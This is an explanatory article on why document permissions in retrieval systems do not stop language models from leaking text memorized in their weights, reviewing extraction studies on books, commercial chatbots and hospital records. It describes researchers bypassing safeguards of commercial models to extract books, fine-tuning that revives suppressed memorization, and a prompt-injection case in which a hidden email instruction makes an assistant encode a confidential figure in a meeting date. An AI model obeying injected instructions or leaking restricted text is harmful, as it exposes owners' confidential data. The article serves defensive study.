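# Access controls on retrieval when the language model has memorized the documents

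## What do document permissions control in a retrieval system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to read before it answers. Companies use RAG to answer staff questions from internal files, and information services use it to answer questions from content they have licensed. These documents usually have permissions. An access control list (ACL) names the users and groups who may read a document, and a RAG system can check that list before it passes the document to the model.

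A model can also reproduce text without retrieving it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and some of the training text remains recoverable from them. If the training data included a restricted document, the model may be able to reveal its contents to someone who has no right to open the file. Access control lists (ACLs) restrict only what the system retrieves, so the protection they still provide depends on what the model memorized and how easily users can extract it.

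*Position*, a paper from Microsoft (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), gives a workplace example of the problem. Bob, an employee outside human resources, isn't allowed to read the company's pay policies, but the company has trained its model on a batch of internal files that includes them. If the company also adds a RAG system whose search index correctly withholds the pay policies from Bob, the model can still reveal their contents when he asks it questions.

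### From log-in to answer

Suppose Bob asks how large a retention bonus a senior engineer can get. He has logged in, so his request carries a token that identifies him. The system translates the token into attributes such as his role, team and projects. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tests OGX, an open-source framework in which the company's existing identity system supplies those attributes.

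The next step is the permission lookup. An entry on an ACL can be one person or a group, such as a mailing list. The pay policy's ACL holds only the HR group, and Bob is not in it. Ordinary code makes this decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization must stay deterministic and outside the language model, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) agrees that nobody should trust a model to decide who should receive a document. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG protection, includes some evidence for this view. An AI-driven role filter called ARBITER had an F1 score of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a plain static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

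Then the search runs. Long before Bob's question, the system split every file into passages, or chunks, and computed an embedding for each one: a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It now computes an embedding for the question and looks for the nearest chunks, often with a keyword search alongside. Nothing in this ranking concerns permission. The pay policy is probably the best match in the whole company for what Bob asked. Arceo and Narsing therefore define secure retrieval with two conditions:

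{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here q is the question, u the user, D the whole collection, θ a relevance threshold and P the permission policy. A search engine without access controls applies only the first condition.

The software adds the chunks that meet both conditions to the prompt, along with Bob's question and the operator's instructions, and the model writes its answer. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in the prompt, so the protection has to come before the chunks are added. If the answer will go to several people, Bhatt and colleagues would require every recipient to have permission for everything in the prompt.

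### Filtering before the search and after it

A retrieval system can apply permissions before or after the search. If it filters before, it narrows the collection to the documents the user may read and searches only those. If it filters after, it finds the best matches in the whole collection and then removes any the user may not read. *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes filtering after the search. The retriever pulls candidates, the software checks whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted ones go to the model. The guide notes that this approach has the advantage of working with any framework or vector database.

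An operator can instead build a separate index for each tenant (a customer or department that shares the system). According to *Curator* (2024), this makes searches faster, because each one covers only the tenant's own documents, but it uses more memory, because shared documents are duplicated across indexes. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also describes gateways that enforce permissions outside the database, and newer schemes that transform the embeddings so that a question under one policy does not match documents under another.

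*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends the early check wherever possible, because a document Bob may not read should not influence his results. A late check allows that influence because forbidden chunks take up places on the candidate list. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with sqlite-vec, a small database that cannot filter during the search, while fetching five times as many candidates as they needed. No forbidden text got through, but the system missed more permitted text as the collection grew. It found everything it should have in a collection of 100 chunks, but only a tenth with 1,000 chunks and 0.2% with 50,000.

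How much a retrieval system leaks depends heavily on where it checks permissions. Arceo and Narsing tested a system with three invented tenants, each with 100 documents, using probes designed to retrieve another tenant's material. Without a permission check, 98 to 100% of the probes returned at least one chunk from another tenant. With the check, none did, and it added about 19 milliseconds to each search. The high leak rate describes an unprotected system under attack, so it is weak evidence about everyday traffic. The check also withstood 90 attempts to persuade the assistant to ignore its restrictions, because the wording of a prompt doesn't change what the database returns.

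In Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), pipelines that checked permissions only after retrieval fetched forbidden chunks in 86.1% of base queries, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues. Leaks into the answers, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords, were less frequent, at 41.3% and 29.5% in the two figures the survey lists. All of these rates fell to zero when authorization came first. A pipeline that removes every forbidden chunk before the model reads anything would presumably still score badly on the 86.1% measure, even though the user would never see the text. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarizes Namboothiri's objection to this design as structural: permission checks should precede every learned component, because restricted text is already inside the pipeline before a late check runs.

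The other widely cited result comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compares two designs. In the first, application code merges search results with permission data. In the second, one PostgreSQL database does both jobs in a single query. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between tenants was 0.2% with the first design and zero with the second. The 0.2% amounts to two queries and comes from a simulation of the filter bugs that application programmers make, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. Liu and colleagues credit the zero to row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that attaches a rule to the table and applies it to every query. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print has the permission conditions written into it by hand, so a programmer could still leave them out, which is the kind of bug the second design was meant to eliminate.

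The database design may not filter "before" the search. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) explains that pgvector, the extension that Budigi and Sirigiri used, leaves filter conditions to PostgreSQL, which tests them on the rows that the vector index has already returned. This order matters little for confidentiality, because forbidden rows never leave the database and the application cannot mishandle them.

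Document permissions depend on correct labels. Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the permission labels in their test bed. When the system treated unlabeled documents as open, it let through 12.5% of the documents it should have refused, and the models copied long passages from most of those. When it treated unlabeled documents as closed, it let no restricted documents through, but ordinary answers became slightly worse.

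### The route through the weights

The model may still reveal the bonus to Bob because his company trained it on the pay policy. This can happen even if the labels are correct, the index doesn't return the policy, and the prompt contains none of its text.

The model draws its answer from a probability distribution p_w(answer | q, C), where q is the query, C is the set of chunks in the prompt, and w is the model's weights. Every control described so far acts on C, but the weights are the same for Bob as for the head of HR. Parametric memory is what the model can produce from w without a document in the prompt.

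People who build access controls for RAG know that these controls don't cover what the model has memorized, but they tend to set the problem aside. Arceo and Narsing write that their design "secures context construction, not parametric memory", and their guarantee excludes leakage of the model's prior knowledge. The zero leakage they report therefore applies only to retrieval. They note that giving each tenant a separate model would isolate the weights too, but consider this too costly at scale.

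Liu and colleagues put 64 ordinary questions to four models of modest size, first with retrieval switched off. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, supplied 24.2% of the expected answers, and Mistral-7B supplied 33.4%. With three retrieved chunks in the prompt, both rose to about two thirds. A filter on retrieval would not have affected the answers given without it, though some of those may be lucky guesses, and the results don't show that the models could recite a document.

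### How a restricted text gets into the weights

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a language model processes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). In fine-tuning, a developer or customer continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Fine-tuning can change the existing weights or train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that the operator can switch on or off for each request. A restricted text can enter the training data at either stage, and may do so before it is restricted.

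An ACL restricts access to one file in one storage system. It does not cover copies of the text elsewhere, so pretraining can still pick up a public or pirated copy. If a former employee once posted a company's pay policy on a forum, a web crawler may have collected it despite the company's permissions on the original. Pretraining can likewise include a novel that its publisher licenses under strict terms if a pirate library offers the full text.

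Bhatt and colleagues consider models fine-tuned on a company's internal files. They argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge in a model more effectively than retrieval does, and that it lowers running costs by shortening prompts. But when the files come from several departments and everyone uses the resulting model, they write, fine-tuning "effectively flattens internal data silos". An adapter trained on the HR files has the same problem whenever it is on, but the operator can turn it off for Bob. Models with built-in permissions start from this option.

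In the remaining case, people lose access to a document after the model has been trained on it. Bob may have worked in HR until May, or the company may have opened the policy to all staff and later closed it. A licence may have expired. A change to an ACL takes effect at the next question because the system checks the ACL each time, but the weights keep what the model learned in training. Even a search index can retain deleted material. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment called *Ghost Vectors*, in which embeddings that a database had marked as deleted stayed in the index, and researchers could partly reconstruct the text from them. Rebuilding the index solves that problem, but the weights have no separate entry for the pay policy that an administrator could delete.

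### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model trained on a document cannot necessarily recite it. A model has memorized a specific training text when its weights encode the text closely enough that it could reproduce it. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized text, verbatim or nearly so. Regurgitation is when a model outputs such text in ordinary use, without anyone trying to obtain it. If Bob questions the assistant persistently until it recites a paragraph of the pay policy, he has extracted it. If he asks for help with an email to a job candidate and the draft contains the same paragraph, the model has regurgitated it. Bhatt and colleagues warn about both, and a company that worries only about attackers will overlook regurgitation.

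"Memorization" and "extraction" are often used loosely, which makes test results easy to misread. Extracting a text shows that the model had memorized it, but a failed attempt does not rule out memorization, because another prompt might have worked. Measured extraction rates are therefore better read as a lower bound on memorization.

All three terms concern wording, which Bob may not care about. Suppose the policy contains this sentence: "Senior engineers may receive a retention bonus of up to 12 percent of base salary after their second year." The model could output the sentence verbatim, paraphrase it, or just answer "12 percent". A test that looks for matching text catches only the first. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose restricted content in paraphrase without having memorized any passage exactly.

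Liu and colleagues show that a guard can stop verbatim copying while doing much less to prevent the recovery of facts. In their experiment, the restricted documents were in the prompt rather than the model's weights. An automated questioner put three queries to Qwen3-8B, adapting each one to the last reply. A guard that blocked matching runs of eight words cut the copying of 20-token passages from 72.5% of cases to none, but the share of hidden facts that the questioner recovered fell only from 60.0% to 48.3%.

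The right measure depends on the purpose of the restriction. A publisher who licenses a novel cares a great deal about its exact wording, while Bob's employer cares whether the model reveals the 12 percent bonus figure, however it is phrased. Facts are also harder to trace than wording. The bonus figure might appear in an old job advertisement, or a model might guess it from what similar companies pay, so a correct answer does not prove that the model learned it from the policy. A full page in the policy's exact words would be much stronger evidence.

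## How much of a document can be recovered from a model's weights?

Most of the evidence on extraction comes from published books, because researchers can check a model's output against the exact text and often know which models trained on it. A novel is also long enough to show whether a model has memorized a few famous lines or whole chapters. Few outsiders could run the same measurements on a company's pay policy, but the methods work on any document. The results for books also show how much the recoverable portion can vary between two texts in the same training set.

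### The standard test

The usual test for memorization uses 100 tokens of training text, or about 75 words. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and lets it continue. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the tester has extracted the passage. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and AI companies use it in their reports on new models. It suits models that simply continue a text, but a chatbot trained to reply to users often won't complete a passage it has memorized.

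In the test's traditional form, the model outputs its most probable token at each step, so a passage either passes or fails. Assistants in everyday use usually pick at random among the more likely tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that the traditional test can therefore underestimate how much text can be extracted. Suppose the model is almost certain of 49 of a passage's 50 tokens, but for the remaining one it gives the right token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 50%. The passage would fail the traditional test every time, but someone sampling at random would get the whole passage in nearly half of their attempts.

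The probabilistic version of the test replaces pass or fail with p, the probability that one attempt reproduces the passage exactly:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

The tester can find p without generating thousands of outputs, by running the 100 tokens through the model once and reading off the probability it gave each actual next token. Since p is the product of 50 of these probabilities, it is tiny unless almost all of them are close to 1. A model that gave each token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9^50 is roughly 0.5%.

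A user can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to extract a passage has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 100 attempts have a 63% chance of extracting it at least once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates that reaching a success probability of P takes at least log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) attempts, which comes to 299 for a 95% chance at p = 0.01. A script could easily make that many attempts. The person running it would still have to work out which of the 299 outputs was the real text, although a passage that kept recurring would be a clue.

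The test also gives the tester 50 tokens of the document, which Bob doesn't have. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that someone who wanted a whole book this way would already need to have half of it. A high p is good evidence that the weights encode a passage. It is harder to say whether an employee who has never seen the policy could find a prompt that produces the passage, though company documents often open with a standard title and clauses that he could guess.

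### Why 50 tokens

A model can output a training text word for word without having memorized it. The simplest way to get it to do so is to paste the passage into the prompt and tell the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. An existing method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a particular sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. On Llama 2 13B, the method found a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

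To separate memorization from ordinary prediction, researchers can run the same measurement on text the model cannot have seen, as a negative control. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When the model had to reproduce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Ordinary prediction therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

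Length helps because many sentences have an obvious next few words, while 50 tokens (about 38 words) contain so many small choices that a model is very unlikely to get them all right by predicting. But 50 is a rule of thumb, and a short match can still count as evidence if unseen text almost never produces one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The tester scores one candidate passage and N unseen passages of the same kind, then calculates

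(1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the result is at or below a false-positive rate that the tester chose in advance, such as 1%, the tester can claim that the model memorized the candidate. With 5,000 unseen passages, the lowest rate the tester can use is about 0.02%. A result above the chosen rate doesn't show whether the model memorized the candidate.

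The unseen passages must resemble the candidate in source, format and length, and they must be new to the model. The second condition can be hard to meet because new books may quote old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent Hunger Games novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which every large model has presumably seen many times. The researchers had to remove these quotations before using the novel as a control.

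The 50-token minimum is a standard of proof that prevents false alarms but excludes anything short, such as the bonus figure in Bob's pay policy.

### What makes a model memorize a text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a model emits more of its training text when the model is larger, the text appears more times in the training data, or the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each doubling of a given factor adds roughly the same amount of emitted text.

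Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, shows the effect of repetition. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and could extract text from only four small areas of the book. These were famous quotations that appear all over the web, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, so Phi 4 had probably memorized them from other sources.

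A longer prompt can extract more of a document from the same weights. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The gains level off, and they couldn't extract some passages at any length they tried. So even if a test with short prompts recovers little of a restricted document, someone who already has ten pages of it might be able to extract the next page.

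Model size is a less reliable guide to how much of any particular book was memorized. Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more of Coates's book than the 8B version, but for the novel *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia 12B had slightly more text that it would reproduce at least half the time. Developers' training choices also make a large difference. Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones in the same size class.

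On this evidence, a model is unlikely to memorize a pay policy that appears once in an enormous pretraining set. It is more likely to memorize one that appears in forty drafts, email attachments and intranet pages, and the ACL on the final version does not reduce the number of copies. Fine-tuning on a small set of files differs from both cases because the policy makes up a much larger share of the training data.

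### Whole books in open-weight models

A model's average extraction rate can be low even when it has memorized some documents almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues sampled random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training, and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages. But the same model had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

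One study measured how much of a single book could be extracted by moving a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, it calculated the probability that the model would reproduce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. The study covered 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments.

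Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were mainly popular titles in the largest Llama models. Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96%, and 43% of the book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over the training, was also in Books3, but its coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model. A publisher therefore can't infer from one title how much of another a model has memorized, even when both were in the same training set.

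The negative controls suggest that the 0.1% threshold is strict, even though it looks low. The researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached the threshold. Every other passage had a probability below 10^−15.

Extracting passages one at a time doesn't come close to recovering a book, because each passage needs its own prefix. So the researchers tried to extract the whole of *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of chapter one and had it continue from its own output, using a decoding method that searches for the most probable continuation. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they supplied the next chapter number. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score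 of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later replaced the fixed threshold with one based on a matched book. For each of four books in Llama's training data, they found a newer book by the same author and set the threshold at the highest probability that the model gave to any of its unseen passages. These thresholds were between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of Coates's essays and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

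But in practice, someone sampling from the model could not get most of that text. A passage with a 10^−21 probability of being generated needs about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Limiting a user to 100,000 attempts per passage reduces the recoverable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if the output may differ by a few tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest calling a text extractably memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than unseen text and someone could realistically extract it.

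For access control, the smaller figure is the better estimate of what a user could obtain, but it isn't a firm limit. The researchers mention another decoding method that recovers some low-probability passages with about as much compute as generating 20 samples. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose such a method, but an employee using the company's assistant usually can't.

### Four commercial models

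Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, so results from open-weight models may not apply to these models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, such as its first sentence, and asked it to continue the text verbatim. If this worked, they repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text.

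Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request, though a filter against recitation interrupted Gemini in early runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

The outputs were rarely exact copies, so the researchers measured near-verbatim recall. Their software finds matching sequences of words, joins sequences that are only a few words apart, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. It then divides the number of remaining words by the length of the book. Text in the wrong order may not count, so the measure is more likely to underestimate extraction than to overestimate it. The table gives the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

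| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Response to a direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Refused; safeguards bypassed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | Complied |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | Complied |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Refused; safeguards bypassed |

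These are individual runs with different settings for each model, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually favorable choice. The researchers tried thirteen books, choosing most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, yet most experiments recovered 10% or less. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright.

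A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700. If Bob's pay policy were twenty pages long, a leak of that size could include much of it.

The 4.0% also doesn't measure how much GPT-4.1 had memorized, because the run ended when the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the openings of later chapters and retried after refusals, they could extract text that the first run had not reached.

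The researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel from July 2025, as a negative control because it was too new for any of the four models to have trained on. None of the models could continue its opening. The researchers also examined some of the output that did not count as extraction and found that it often reused plot elements, themes and character names from the book they were trying to extract. Permissions on a confidential file may be meant to protect details like these.

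Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. Newer models have since replaced the other three. The percentages describe those versions, and companies can change training and safeguards between releases.

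### The dispute over fine-tuned models

The highest figures for commercial models come from Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They argue that safeguards only suppress memorized books and that a little fine-tuning brings them back. They fine-tuned three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) to write out a passage of prose from a summary of its plot, a plausible task for a commercial writing assistant. Then they gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

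In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on an author's books and tested them on another book by the same author. In another, they fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books by the paper's measure, and some verbatim passages exceeded 460 words. Since the test books were not in the fine-tuning data, the researchers conclude that the models had memorized them in pretraining.

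The dispute is mainly about how to measure recovery. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measures coverage using 100 outputs generated from each book excerpt's summary. Its project page explains that the researchers marked every word of the book in a run of at least five words shared with any of those outputs, then unmarked runs that also appeared in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words that remain marked.

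Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues group the paper with studies that use matches too short to distinguish memorization from prediction, or prompts that give away the text, without a comparison against unseen documents. Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 38. Ordinary prose is full of runs like "at the end of the", and generating a hundred outputs for each excerpt gives many chances to match one. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was based on.

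The summaries may also let a model guess the original wording without having memorized it, because they are about half as long as the original excerpts, keep the events in order and name the characters. Suppose a novel contains the words "Maria and her brother walked back to the harbor", and the summary reads "Maria, accompanied by her brother, walks back in the evening to the harbor". A good writer could produce the original nine words from that summary alone. But the two sentences share no run of five words, so the trimming step removes nothing and all nine words count as memorized. The Murakami experiment doesn't rule this out, because the researchers still made each test book's summaries from the book itself.

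The experiments generated 100 outputs per excerpt, which added up to more than 24,000 books' worth of text. At about 100,000 tokens per book, GPT-4o alone generated roughly 810 million tokens, which costs over $10,000 at OpenAI's list prices. The result is still a collection of fragments mixed with text that isn't from the book, and someone would need a copy of the book to pick out the fragments and put them in order. The coverage figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a novel a reader without a licence could get. Ahmed and colleagues' measure comes much closer, because it counts long passages in their original order.

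The original paper included a control in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books. In the abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the resulting extraction as near zero. That is hard to reconcile with their own measure, by which GPT-4o had 19.4% coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after the synthetic training, compared with 6.3% before any fine-tuning. In the revised abstract, they claim only that there was far less extraction than with real books.

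The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a later revision adds some of the missing evidence, a breakdown of coverage by the length of the matching run. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the coverage came from runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% came from runs of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.54%, so passages of 50 words or more made up only about 3% of a typical book. That is still several pages of exact text in a novel, but far less than 85 to 90%.

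The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books, the average coverage was 0.90%. When they compared a book with the outputs their models had written for an unrelated book, it was 11.10%. When they compared each book with the outputs written for it, the average was 35.24% for models fine-tuned on the same author's work and 48.54% for models fine-tuned on Murakami's. Chance overlap between two pieces of literary prose therefore can't explain the whole result.

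But the 11.10% doesn't include the effect of the summaries. The outputs in that comparison came from summaries of a different book, whose characters and events gave them no help in matching the book they were scored against. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest verbatim match, which is some evidence that the summaries aren't responsible for the longest matches. However, most of the coverage comes from short passages, which this evidence doesn't address.

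Testing the models on books published after their training data ended would measure the combined effect of chance and leakage. The researchers would summarize a new novel, give the summaries to the same fine-tuned models, generate 100 outputs per excerpt and calculate coverage, all as before. The models couldn't have memorized the novel, so nearly all of the coverage would be false positives. Most of the reported effect would remain if new novels scored around 12%, but at around 35% the average for same-author fine-tuning would be no evidence of memorization.

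DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay after it received a summary, and no summary could supply that many exact words in order. The researchers also searched two very large collections of web text for the extracted passages longer than 150 words. About 13% were in neither collection, even ignoring differences in case and punctuation. Of the 81 test books, 80 were in at least one of two pirated libraries. This is circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies.

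The experiment on Llama-3.1-405B is the most useful for the question of permissions because Meta released both the pretrained-only base model and the version it then trained to follow instructions. The base model reached 92.0% coverage, with verbatim passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to 10.5–24.5% in the instruction-tuned version, then rose to 49.7–80.3% after Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned that version.

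These percentages use the same disputed measure, and the lowest is no higher than the chance level. Fine-tuning on novels might also make a model better at guessing how a novelist would phrase a summary, which would raise the number of short matches without any memorization. But chance and leakage can't account for a 2,680-word passage, and the fine-tuning data didn't contain the test books. Instruction tuning probably made the model much less likely to recite the books but left a good deal of their text in the weights. If a company questions its chat assistant about a restricted document and gets nothing back, the assistant may still reproduce the text after another department fine-tunes it for an unrelated task.

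## What changes when an organization fine-tunes on its own files?

Fine-tuning on internal files puts many permissions behind one. The pay policy and the sales forecasts each have their own ACL, but once a company has trained a model on both, it has a single set of weights, and all it can check is whether a person may use the model. If ACL(d) is the set of people who may read document d, and U is the set of people who can query a model trained on it, then the people who might learn something from d are

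ACL(d) ∪ U

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its files, including a pay policy that only the 12 people in HR can open, and all 3,000 employees use the assistant. The policy's potential audience grows from 12 to 3,000, although its access control list still names only the HR group. Every other department that contributes training files exposes them in the same way. How much anyone learns depends on what the model memized and what they ask it, and the measured rates range from almost nothing to almost everything.

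### What the Microsoft paper argues and what it demonstrates

Bhatt and colleagues warned in September 2025 about accidental and paraphrased leaks, and argued that the material at risk includes strategic plans, internal policies and confidential messages as well as personal data. Software can search for phone numbers by their format, but it can't search for a plan to close an office that way.

The paper's section on fine-tuning reports no leakage rates of its own and relies on earlier extraction research and a hypothetical example. For accidental leakage, it cites a news story about Microsoft Copilot customers who found that the tool could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails, which sounds more like loose file permissions than memorization. The attack it works through is on retrieval. A hidden instruction in an incoming email gets an assistant to look up a confidential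 revenue figure and encode it in a proposed meeting date. The paper's remedy, which allows only people cleared for every training file to use the model, doesn't depend on how often models leak.

### Evidence from hospital records

Hospital records are a reasonable stand-in for company files because they are private, repetitive and full of details about particular people. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They gave each model the beginning of a training record, had it generate 500 tokens, and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched the rest of the record.

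With a 50-token prompt, Llama-3-Instruct-8B produced such a run in 2.29% of cases after fine-tuning and in none before. With a 500-token prompt, the rate was 28.17% after fine-tuning, but it was already 7.24% before, presumably because hospital notes reuse stock phrases and a long prompt contains much of the record. Runs of 50 tokens were much rarer, at 0.22% with the short prompt and 5.47% with the long one.

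The number of passes through the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues saved the second model, Med-Llama-3-8B, after each of ten passes. Memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model's diagnoses were still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the 30-token rate was 7.53%. Three more passes made the diagnoses worse and raised the rate to 11.61%. Developers usually stop training when accuracy stops improving, which would have avoided some of this memorization but not most of it.

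Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. The researchers checked each one against the patient's notes. Without the same count for the untuned model, it is hard to tell how many matched by chance, which is fairly easy for an age. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 98 sensitive items outside the standard list of identifiers, such as laboratory findings and histories of substance abuse. This partly supports the claim that more than personal identifiers can leak, but 32 of the 98 items only stated who had provided the patient's medical history, such as a daughter.

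*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found much less leakage from adapters trained to write follow-up plans on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The researchers prompted the models with the 50 tokens before a person's name and counted correct completions. Llama 3.2 1B got one name right both before and after fine-tuning. The count fell from 13 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51 to 40 for Gemma 3 12B.

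One reason may be that the names appeared only in the input. The training rewarded the models for writing the right plan, and predicting a name would have added little to that reward. When a company trains a model to continue its documents, every sentence is a training target, which may not be the case when it trains the model on questions and answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also trained for a narrow task and still recovered text from the records.

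### More copies, more leakage

Company files are repetitive. The same phone number may be in hundreds of email signatures, and a bonus figure in every draft of a policy. To measure how repetition affects memorization, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 1 to 50 copies of each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples. They trained adapters for four small models and gave each model the text that came before a planted value. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, mixed with 14,500 others, all from the energy company Enron. Both experiments used three passes through the data. The table gives the share of values that the models reproduced.

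| Model | Target | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Planted values | Near 0 | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | The same 50 planted values at each level | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Planted values | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 7.7% |
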